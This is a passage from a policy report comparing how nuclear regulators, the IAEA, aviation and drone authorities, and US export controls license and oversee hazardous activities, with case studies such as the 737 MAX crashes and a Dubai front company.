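The NRC and GAO disagree more fundamentally about what counts as harm. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The NRC judges the danger by early deaths and direct radiation injuries, which even a large dirty bomb would probably not cause. In a 2024 review, GAO argued that the NRC should also count the cost of panic, evacuation and clean-up. It cited Sandia National Laboratories estimates of $24 billion to $30 billion for one attack, and a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, where a leak of less than a Category 3 quantity of caesium closed a building for almost two years and cost $156 million. The NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012.

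NRC staff concluded in 2017 that the risk didn't justify the cost of better tracking. In 2023 dollars, their most expensive option would cost regulators and industry together about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year to run, or about $2.8 million a year if the set-up cost is spread over ten years. On Sandia's lower figure, the benefits would cover that cost if the system reduced the annual chance of an attack by about 1 in 8,600. Nobody knows whether it would. But requiring sellers to make a phone call should cost much less than tracking every source. In the foreign vendor's case, a single call was enough.

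Verification wouldn't stop people who already have access. In April 2019 police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radiography devices from his employer. According to a court filing, he intended to release the radioactive material at a shopping mall.

### Reactors and their control rooms

Reactors face much heavier oversight, partly because the United States has fewer than 100 power reactors. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) outlines the two traditional routes to a licence. Under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, a company gets a construction permit and later an operating licence. Under Part 52, it can get a single combined licence, but must show before loading fuel that it has built the plant as approved. An operating licence initially lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time.

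Each licence comes with detailed conditions, such as which emergency pumps must be working and how long the plant can run with one out of service before it has to shut down. To change a condition, the company must apply for an amendment.

The staff at the controls also need personal licences. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, usually on a simulator of the plant where they will work. The licence lasts six years and requires continuing training and medical checks. Nuclear law therefore regulates the plant, the company that runs it and the people who operate it.

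The NRC has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978, and in recent decades there have usually been at least two per site. These resident inspectors can walk into the control room unannounced, watch maintenance work and read the plant's internal fault reports. The NRC limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't become too close to its staff. The OPCW monitors chemical plants much less closely.

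Companies must also notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many less serious events, such as a shutdown that the licence conditions require. They normally have 60 days to submit a written report on the causes. The NRC publishes most of these reports, so other plants can look for the same fault.

If a company breaks the rules, the NRC can fine it, order changes, or suspend or revoke its licence. It rarely needs to revoke one. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. Few companies could ignore such an order, since a reactor can't be moved and each idle day is expensive.

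### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) notes that the agency has since issued changes so quickly that they are hard to track.

The largest completed change, Part 53, stems from a 2019 instruction from Congress. NRC (2026) announced it on 25 March as the first new reactor licensing framework in decades, and it took effect on 29 April. The older rules assume a large reactor cooled by ordinary water, so a company with a gas-cooled or molten-salt design has to seek exemptions from requirements that make no sense for it. Part 53 sets more general safety standards and lets the company use risk analysis to show how its design meets them. It is optional, and Morgan Lewis'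 *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that Parts 50 and 52 remain available. The drawback of this flexibility is that the regulator has to judge an argument about risk where it could once have checked a design against a fixed requirement.

The NRC made more changes in the autumn. One rule lets applicants use test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already authorised. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Another rule is meant to resolve most contested licensing hearings in about a year, and the simplest in about six months. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent advisory committee on reactor safety to novel designs and other issues that matter for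 safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

Proposals from earlier in the year go further. On 1 July the NRC proposed new rules for almost every stage of a plant's life, from design approval to decommissioning. The same day, it proposed to stop requiring companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", though the existing dose limits would remain, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Proposals in April and May covered the security of Category 1 and 2 sources and the licensing of radioactive materials more generally.

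A reactor company still needs permission, and the completed reforms mainly change how it gets it and how fast. The more serious worry is whether the NRC can decide independently. Nuclear News' *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* reports that people have questioned this because the president's orders seem to give other agencies more say over reactor projects. A White House deadline could also make it harder for NRC staff to delay a weak application.

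### What licensing costs

The NRC estimates that its July proposal could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", a point on which the regulator now largely agrees with its critics.

NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its first design for certification by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC completed the certification in January 2023. Applicants also pay for the NRC's time, at a standard rate of about $300 an hour, although a 2024 law led to a much lower rate for advanced reactors. These costs are a serious obstacle for a start-up with no sales.

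But licensing took up a fairly small part of the best-known recent delay, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The plant's owners applied for a combined licence for two new reactors in 2008 and received it in 2012. The reactors then took until 2023 and 2024 to enter service, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The total saving the NRC expects from its July proposal is about a tenth of Vogtle's overrun. Some of the construction problems involved meeting regulatory requirements, so regulation and construction aren't entirely separate causes, but faster licensing would not have kept the project within budget.

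The NRC has often responded to complaints about delay by pointing to the quality of applications. In January 2022 it rejected the start-up Oklo's application for a small reactor in Idaho because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. The agency can now move faster than it used to. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's construction permit in Wyoming after about 18 months, instead of the 27 originally planned. That review used the old Part 50 rules, which suggests that staffing, management and political pressure can matter as much as the text of the rules.

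### Who pays after an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settles in advance who pays for a reactor accident. The plant's operator must carry the maximum available private insurance, which has been $500 million per site since 2024. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the large power reactors in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. The Act caps liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay more.

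This insurance covers anyone who is legally liable for the accident. If a faulty valve causes a meltdown, victims can claim against the operator's cover without finding out who made the valve, and the manufacturer doesn't pay out of its own pocket. Lawyers call this economic channelling. Most other countries with nuclear power use legal channelling, under which victims can generally sue only the operator.

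Channelling liability to the operator puts the cost of an accident on the party that runs the plant and can insure it. It also keeps suppliers in the market. India passed a law in 2010 that let operators recover damages from suppliers in some cases, and over the next fifteen years no American or French company began building a reactor there. But channelling also gives suppliers less to lose from careless work, so the regulator has to check their quality in other ways.

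The limit on total liability is harder to defend. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the limit. But in 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. An American accident on that scale would cost many times what the pool holds and leave victims or taxpayers to cover the rest. Most holders of smaller radioactive sources, such as hospitals and construction companies, aren't part of the scheme. GAO found that commercial insurers generally try to exclude radiological attacks, so the government might have to pay for a dirty bomb as well.

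### How the IAEA accounts for plutonium

Licences and liability work on companies that answer to a government, but a government could itself divert nuclear material to a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the IAEA verify all their nuclear material, and supplier states usually require this verification before they export any. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer.

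Inspectors check whether nuclear material is missing, because they can't observe a government's intentions. Their basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

A plant that handles plutonium keeps accounts rather like a warehouse. At the end of each period, its staff measure what is there and calculate a balance:

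unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg. That leaves 10 kg unaccounted for, which is more than one significant quantity. Even so, none of it may have been diverted, because every measurement has some error and some plutonium always sticks to pipes or ends up in waste.

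At a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects the annual material balance to have a standard error of about 1 percent of the material measured. For 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, that is 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they should investigate when the balance shows more than about 132 kg missing, or 1.645 standard errors. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error could push the balance either way. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or about 264 kg in all. That is 33 times the 8 kg that the IAEA calls a significant quantity. If someone took 8 kg, the balance would trigger an alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nobody had taken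 anything.

More frequent balances help inspectors detect sudden losses. A monthly balance at the same plant would cover about 667 kg, with an error of 6.7 kg, so inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg. They would find it harder to catch a slow diversion, because a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month and could hide a small, steady loss.

The IAEA therefore supplements accounting with seals, cameras and inspectors. Once inspectors have verified a container of plutonium, they can seal it, and they don't need to measure the contents again as long as the seal is intact. Cameras record movements in storage areas. At the largest reprocessing plants, inspectors are present whenever the plant is running, take their own samples and monitor the levels in the tanks. Anyone removing plutonium would have to falsify the accounts and also get it past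 the cameras and seals. This must raise the chance of detection well above 6 percent, though it is hard to say by how much, because the reliability of a camera system is harder to calculate than the error in a balance.

Large amounts of nuclear material can go missing unnoticed, as an accident in Britain showed. In April 2005, staff at the THORP reprocessing plant discovered that about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing roughly 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities), had leaked from a broken pipe over several months. They had missed earlier signs of the leak. The liquid had stayed inside a sealed concrete cell, so nobody could have stolen it.

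Even perfect accounts cover only the material a state declares. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the research centre where IAEA inspectors were checking its declared material. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary.

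In North Korea, inspectors detected a false declaration but could only report it. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The inspectors reported this to the IAEA's board and, through it, to the UN Security Council. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following month, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

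## How aviation law sets duties by operation

Aviation law, like nuclear law, licenses equipment, companies and people separately, but its requirements depend far more on how the aircraft is used. An owner taking friends on a trip and an airline selling tickets can fly the same aircraft under very different rules. Most countries base their rules on the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules in the United States, while the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shares this work with national authorities in Europe.

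### Certificates for designs, aircraft, airlines and crew

The design of a new airliner needs a type certificate. The manufacturer has to use calculations, ground tests and test flights to show that the design meets the safety standards for its class. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which it gets by showing that its factory can reliably build copies of the approved design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is in a safe condition. This certificate stays valid only if the owner maintains the aircraft properly.

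An airline needs an operator certificate before it can sell tickets. The FAA examines its managers, manuals, training and maintenance, and watches it run trial flights without paying passengers. The certificate comes with a list of the aircraft types the airline may use, the regions it may serve and the kinds of flying it may do. Pilots, mechanics and the dispatchers who plan airline flights hold personal licences, and pilots need an additional rating for each type of jet or large aircraft they fly.

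A prototype can't get an ordinary airworthiness certificate, because nobody has approved its design yet. The FAA can instead give it an experimental certificate for a stated purpose, such as research. The holder can't carry paying passengers and normally has to keep away from densely populated areas. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) reviews experimental aircraft as one precedent for governing AI systems that a company uses only internally.

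### One jet under three sets of rules

The Embraer 145 is a twin-engine jet that seats up to 50 people. Someone who fits one out as a private jet and flies it for pleasure comes under Part 91 of the FAA's regulations. The owner needs no operator certificate, and two people with private pilot's licences could legally fly it if the captain had a rating for the type.

If a charter company flies the jet for hire and the jet has no more than 30 passenger seats, Part 135 applies. The company must hold an operator certificate, run an approved training programme, carry out drug testing and limit its pilots' hours. The captain needs an airline transport licence, the highest grade, but the first officer needs only a commercial licence.

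Scheduled airline service comes under Part 121. Both pilots need the airline transport licence, which normally takes at least 1,500 hours of flying, and must stop flying for airlines at 65. A licensed dispatcher shares responsibility with the captain and can stop a flight from leaving. The same aircraft design may be flown privately, but a ticket buyer knows much less about the crew and the maintenance than a private owner does, and has no say in either.

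Companies can also design their business to fit a particular set of rules. JSX, a Texas company, sells individual seats on a published timetable, as an airline does. But it flies 30-seat Embraer jets and operates them as public charters, so Part 135 applies to it. The main pilots' union and some large airlines called this a loophole. JSX argued that it exceeded the legal minimum and had a good safety record. In June 2024 the FAA said it would propose bringing such flights under the airline rules. It's hard to see why passengers on a timetabled flight should need less protection because the seller calls it a charter.

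### Three categories of drone flight

Drones are the clearest case of regulation by operation, because an operator's legal duties often depend largely on where the drone is flown. The EU has applied a common system with three categories since 2021.

The open category covers drones under 25 kg that stay within the pilot's sight, below 120 metres and away from crowds. Most pilots have to register and pass an online test, but they don't need permission for each flight. The rules within the category still depend partly on weight. A drone under 250 grams may fly over the occasional bystander, but the heaviest have to stay well away from houses.

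Flights outside those limits usually fall into the specific category, where the operator normally needs authorisation from the national authority. The certified category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying people or dangerous goods that could seriously harm others. These flights need approvals similar to those for crewed aircraft.

To get an authorisation in the specific category, an operator generally works through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The current version is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Its target for deaths on the ground is fewer than one per million flight hours. In uncontrolled airspace, where air traffic controllers don't keep aircraft apart, its target for mid-air collisions is fewer than one per ten million hours. EASA chose these targets so that drones would be no more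 dangerous to bystanders than crewed aircraft.

### How the risk assessment works

The operator starts by describing the flight, including the drone, the crew, the route and what the crew will do if something goes wrong. The operator then adds a zone around the planned flight area where the crew can recover a drone that strays, and a strip of ground beyond it where the drone should come down if they can't.

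The next step is to determine the ground risk class, a number from 1 to 10. It depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the highest population density in the area at risk. The operator can lower the number, for example by showing that most people below will be indoors or by fitting a parachute. Each point lower represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk.

The air risk class, from a to d, reflects how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. The operator can lower the class by restricting when or where the drone flies, and must then address the remaining risk, usually by keeping the drone in sight or using equipment that detects other aircraft.

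The two classes together determine the assurance level, from I to VI, which EASA calls the SAIL. The operator must also show that an out-of-control drone is unlikely to fly into a more crowded area nearby. Finally, the operator works through 17 safety objectives, covering matters such as maintenance, crew training and design reliability, and assembles the evidence for the authority.

The assurance level determines how much proof each objective needs. At low robustness, the operator's declaration is generally enough. Medium robustness usually requires evidence, and at high robustness the authority or a body it designates checks the claim. The rating is the lower of the safeguard's strength and the strength of its proof, so an excellent safeguard with weak proof counts as weak.

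### The same drone over fields and over a town

Suppose a company has a 15 kg multirotor drone that is 1.5 metres across and has a top speed of 20 metres per second. The company wants to use it to survey crops on large fields with fewer than five people per square kilometre, and to inspect roofs in a town with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. Both jobs involve flying beyond the pilot's sight, below 120 metres, in uncontrolled airspace away from airports.

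The table applies EASA's current tables to both jobs. This assumes that the area around the fields averages fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, that the area around the town is no more densely populated than the town, and that there are no crowds of more than 40,000 nearby.

| Step | Large fields | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ground risk class | 3 | 6 |
| Reduction because most people are indoors | None | 1 |
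| Final ground risk class | 3 | 5 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| Required ability to detect and avoid aircraft | Low | Medium |
| Assurance level | II | IV |
| Required containment | Low | Low |
| Safety objectives | 6 need no proof, 10 low, 1 medium | 13 medium, 4 high |
| Evidence for the design | Designer's statement may be enough | Verification report from EASA |

To fly over the fields, the company mainly has to write sensible procedures and declare that it follows them. To fly over the town, it needs an organisational certificate and a drone whose design EASA has examined. A start-up might meet the requirements for the fields in weeks, but it probably couldn't meet those for the town without the manufacturer's help.

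SORA assumes that a crash by a drone in this size class endangers anyone within an area of 65 square metres. Over the town, at 5,000 people per square kilometre, that area would contain 0.325 people on average if everyone were outdoors, or about 0.03 if nine in ten were sheltered indoors. Over the fields, at the upper limit of five people per square kilometre, the figure is about 0.0003. A crash over the town is therefore about 100 times as likely to kill someone, which matches the difference of two ground risk classes.

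To stay within one death per million hours on these assumptions, the company could lose control of the drone no more than once every 32,500 hours over the town, or once every 325 hours over the fields. EASA's *Guidelines for UAS operations in the open and specific category* (2025) suggest that an operation at level II might fail about once in 100 hours. That rate appears too high, but the calculation overstates the risk from this drone because it uses the highest density in the band and a crash area meant for drones up to three metres across. SORA sorts flights into broad bands, so its numbers are not precise forecasts.

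The company could try to reduce the burden of flying over the town. The decision tree from Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, puts low flights over towns in air risk class c, but EASA's guidelines say that b is often reasonable because few European cities have much helicopter traffic. Class b would ease the requirement to detect other aircraft, but the ground risk would keep the assurance level at IV. A parachute that cut the danger by 90 percent would lower the ground risk to 4, but on its own it would leave the level at IV because of the air risk. With both changes, the level would drop to III and the authority could accept the designer's statement about the drone.

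The authorisation for the fields could be generic, valid wherever conditions match those in the approval. Under EASA's guidelines, a flight that starts in air risk class c should get a precise authorisation tied to particular coordinates, because operators and authorities often disagree about local data. The farm survey might avoid the full assessment, because EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) include a standard scenario for sparsely populated areas, which an operator can use by making a declaration. The drone must have the right class marking, the operator must keep uninvolved people out of the area, and the flight can extend up to one kilometre, or two with an observer watching for aircraft.

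The risk score can depend heavily on how detailed the population map is. According to the consultancy Egis, the drone company FlyingBasket found that more detailed maps could inflate the score. The score is based on the densest square on the map, and a small square may contain little besides one block of flats. EASA now suggests a standard grid size for each flight height, such as 200-metre squares for flights up to about 150 metres high.

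SORA also does not cover security or privacy. Like the EU's chemical authorisations, it assumes a well-meaning applicant, so it leaves stopping attackers to the police and separate security rules.

### The American rule on longer flights

The United States still allows most commercial drone flights beyond the pilot's sight only through individual waivers from Part 107, its 2016 rule for small drones. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a serious limitation in disasters, when the areas that need inspection may stretch for dozens of miles.

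In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 to make such flights routine. Smaller operations would need a permit, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate and a safety management system. Responsibility would rest mainly with the company rather than with a licensed pilot. According to Dronedesk's *FAA Part 108 vs EASA SORA 2.5 vs UK CAA SORA*, the FAA would define five categories of population density, while the EU lets operators assess the risk themselves. The American approach should be more predictable, but it leaves less room for an unusual operation that is safer than its category suggests.

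Part 108 was still not final on 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. The FAA had already missed a 1 February deadline set by executive order.

DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, attributes the delay to a dispute about right of way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, with exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. This would be a large change for private pilots, who can't easily avoid small drones they can't see. The FAA reopened the question for public comment in January. Ryan notes that the GAO later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions.

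### Safety management and reports of near misses

A certificate establishes that an airline was fit to fly when the FAA approved it, and a safety management system is meant to keep the airline fit to fly. The airline names a senior executive who is accountable for safety. It also looks for hazards, judges how likely and how serious they are, introduces controls and checks whether the controls work. For example, if recorded flight data showed that crews were approaching one airport too fast, the airline might change its procedure and see whether the fast approaches stopped.

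The FAA has required safety management systems at scheduled airlines since 2018. In 2024 it extended the requirement to charter companies, air tour operators and the main aircraft manufacturers, with deadlines in 2027. The approach suits companies whose risks differ, but it can turn into paperwork. An inspector may find it easier to confirm that a risk register exists than to judge whether anyone acts on it.

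Aviation oversight depends on information about things that nearly went wrong. EU law requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff to report listed occurrences within 72 hours, and their organisations have another 72 hours to inform the authority. The final analysis should normally follow within three months. Employers can't punish staff for honest mistakes they report, but this protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

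The United States combines mandatory reports with a confidential reporting system prompted by a crash. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

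NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and has received more than two million reports. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA pays for the system but doesn't see who reported, because pilots are reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of some other way, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must be unintentional, can't involve a crime or an accident, and must be the pilot's first in five years. These limits seem sensible. Broader immunity would protect reckless people, and the FAA would probably hear about far fewer violations if it offered no immunity.

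Voluntary reports are much better for learning that a particular kind of mistake is possible than for counting events, since nobody knows how many events go unreported.

### Investigators without enforcement powers

When an accident happens, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Its purpose is to prevent future accidents, and American courts can't admit its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a damages claim. The NTSB can only make recommendations, which the department has to answer within 90 days but can refuse to adopt.

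A collision near Washington in January 2025 exposed a weakness in this system. An army helicopter struck an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport had come within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The data contained warning signs, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

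### What the accident record can prove

Airline travel has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger's risk of death per boarding worldwide fell about 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. American passenger airlines went from February 2009 until the Washington collision in January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person.

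General aviation in the United States, which includes private flying, has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, some hundreds of times the airlines' rate. The gap fits the idea that stricter duties save lives, but it doesn't measure their effect. Private pilots often fly alone in single-engine aircraft from small airfields, and many fly only occasionally, so airlines would probably be safer even under identical rules.

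The improvement in safety over time is also hard to attribute. Jet engines became more reliable, simulators improved, and aircraft gained equipment that warns of mountains and other traffic. Regulators deserve some of the credit because they required airlines to install much of this equipment. But airlines and manufacturers also had commercial reasons to avoid crashes, and probably no one can separate these causes cleanly.

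Some individual rules have weak support even though the system as a whole works well. Congress passed the law behind the 1,500-hour requirement after a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, but both pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. European airlines can hire first officers with a few hundred hours and intensive simulator training, and their safety record is comparable. This is decent evidence against the 1,500-hour threshold, though not against pilot training requirements in general.

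### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of a new airliner, the 737 MAX, showed what can happen when design approval fails. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA had certified the MAX in 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it first approved in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than on older 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added the MCAS software to compensate. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The revised software could activate on a reading from a single sensor.

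Boeing's own staff did much of the checking, because American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Around 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office that supervised them had about 45. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the delegated staff who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

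The FAA has good reasons to delegate. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also tend to know the design best. But delegation depends on the company telling the regulator about important changes, and here that communication failed badly. Some FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but the engineers responsible for certifying the system did not.

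In its safety assessment, Boeing also assumed, optimistically, that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds, as they would to other faults that move the tail. It had not tested how crews would cope with the several alarms that the same faulty sensor could set off at once. In one of its own simulator sessions, in 2012, a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

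The omission also affected training. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 with a short computer course and no simulator session, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that proved impossible. In 2016 it asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, and its officials who decided on training didn't know about the low-speed version. Most pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash.

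The airline's own duties offered some protection, but not enough. The day before the crash, a different Lion Air crew landed the same aircraft safely despite the same fault. Their report left out important details, and the airline put the aircraft back into service. Better reporting might have saved the next flight, but even a diligent crew would not have known about software that the manufacturer had removed from their manual.

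The FAA's response after the Lion Air crash is harder to excuse. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the aircraft for 20 months, but only after the second crash, when most other major regulators had already grounded it.

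### Whether the 2020 reforms worked

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with them. The law also requires better evidence about how pilots react to failures, and it limits the FAA's power to delegate work on new safety-critical features before it has reviewed them.

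The evidence so far is mixed. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event, and regulators now require simulator training. No MAX has crashed because of MCAS since it returned to service. But these fixes resulted from the grounding, so they provide little evidence of whether the new law would catch a different flaw in a future design.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts after a repair. Nobody died. The failure was in production rather than design. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and criticised the FAA for not dealing with repeated problems at the factory. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks of its production process in an FAA audit after the incident. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's senior managers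 and other staff had very different views of the company's safety culture.

The FAA has at least become more willing to use its powers. It limited production of the MAX to 38 a month after the panel blew out, and raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one aircraft, for a series of violations. According to the FAA, in one of them a Boeing employee pressed a colleague, who had delegated authority, to sign off a MAX that the colleague had found did not meet the standards, so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule.

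## How export controls screen end users, and the 2026 orders on AI models

A government has little power to inspect a buyer in another country, so export controls put most of the duties on the seller, who has to find out who is buying and why before anything leaves the country. Governments built this system for goods such as machine tools, chemicals and computer chips, and for the know-how behind them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used it for the first time to restrict who could use an AI model.

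### Lists, licences and red flags

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers most American controls on dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled items, but whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

Corrosion-resistant pumps, for example, are on the list because they are as useful in a nerve agent factory as in a fertiliser plant. An American manufacturer can usually ship one to Germany without a licence but needs one for Egypt. Most ordinary goods aren't on the list, and companies can send them to most countries freely.

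A seller applying for a licence must name the final user and the purpose. BIS may also ask for an end-user statement, in which the buyer describes the intended use and promises not to pass the item on without permission. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications, and American officials visit some buyers before or after delivery. An end-user statement gives little assurance unless someone checks it, as was true of the licence that GAO forged to buy radioactive material.

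Sellers must also watch for red flags. Some of BIS's examples match the EU's warning signs for explosives ingredients, such as a customer who won't say what a product is for. Others are specific to equipment, such as a customer who turns down routine installation and training. A seller who sees a red flag must resolve it before going ahead, or ask BIS. Deliberately not asking questions is no defence, because the regulations treat wilful ignorance as knowledge.

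### Controls triggered by the buyer or the use

Before 1991 Iraq equipped its weapons programmes partly with ordinary industrial goods that no control list covered. The United States and other countries responded with catch-all rules, also called end-use controls, which require a licence for any item, listed or not, if the seller knows that the buyer will use it for certain purposes, such as making chemical weapons or missiles. Other American rules cover military and military-intelligence users in named countries.

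End-use controls resemble the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, since both cover unlisted items that somebody intends to misuse. But end-use controls usually depend on what the seller knows, and a buyer with a good cover story can deceive the seller. To reduce this problem, BIS publishes an Entity List of companies and people who can't receive specified items without a licence. It can also send a company an "is-informed letter", a private notice that particular exports now need a licence.

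An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In August 2022, for instance, Commerce informed Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed a licence to sell their most advanced AI chips to China, and it published a rule in October. Keeping the letters secret lets the government act quickly on intelligence, but other companies can't see what standard it applied.

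US law can treat sharing information within the country as an export. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in its Texas office, this counts as a "deemed export" to China, and the company may need a licence first. Permanent residents are exempt. The rule covers technology and source code, so a foreign student at an American university can often operate a controlled machine without a licence, as long as nobody shares the controlled know-how behind it.

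### A front company in Dubai

In the mid-2000s, a network around Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company, bought American electronics and sent many of them to Iran. American prosecutors said its members hid the destination from suppliers. The purchases included thousands of microcontrollers, cheap programmable chips used in household appliances. BIS said that parts like these had ended up in bombs used against American-led forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. The control list did little to stop the trade because such common parts generally needed no licence for export to Dubai.

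In June 2006 BIS required a licence for anything under its jurisdiction going to Mayrow or its associates. The United Arab Emirates passed its own export control law in 2007. In 2008 BIS widened the Entity List, which it had used mostly against weapons of mass destruction, to cover anyone acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. It then listed dozens of people and companies from Mayrow's network.

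These changes let BIS block a buyer without linking it to a particular weapons programme. But the owners of a front company can register another under a new name, so the list needs constant updating. As of July 2026, BIS had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to the think tank CSIS (reported in S&P Global, 2026).

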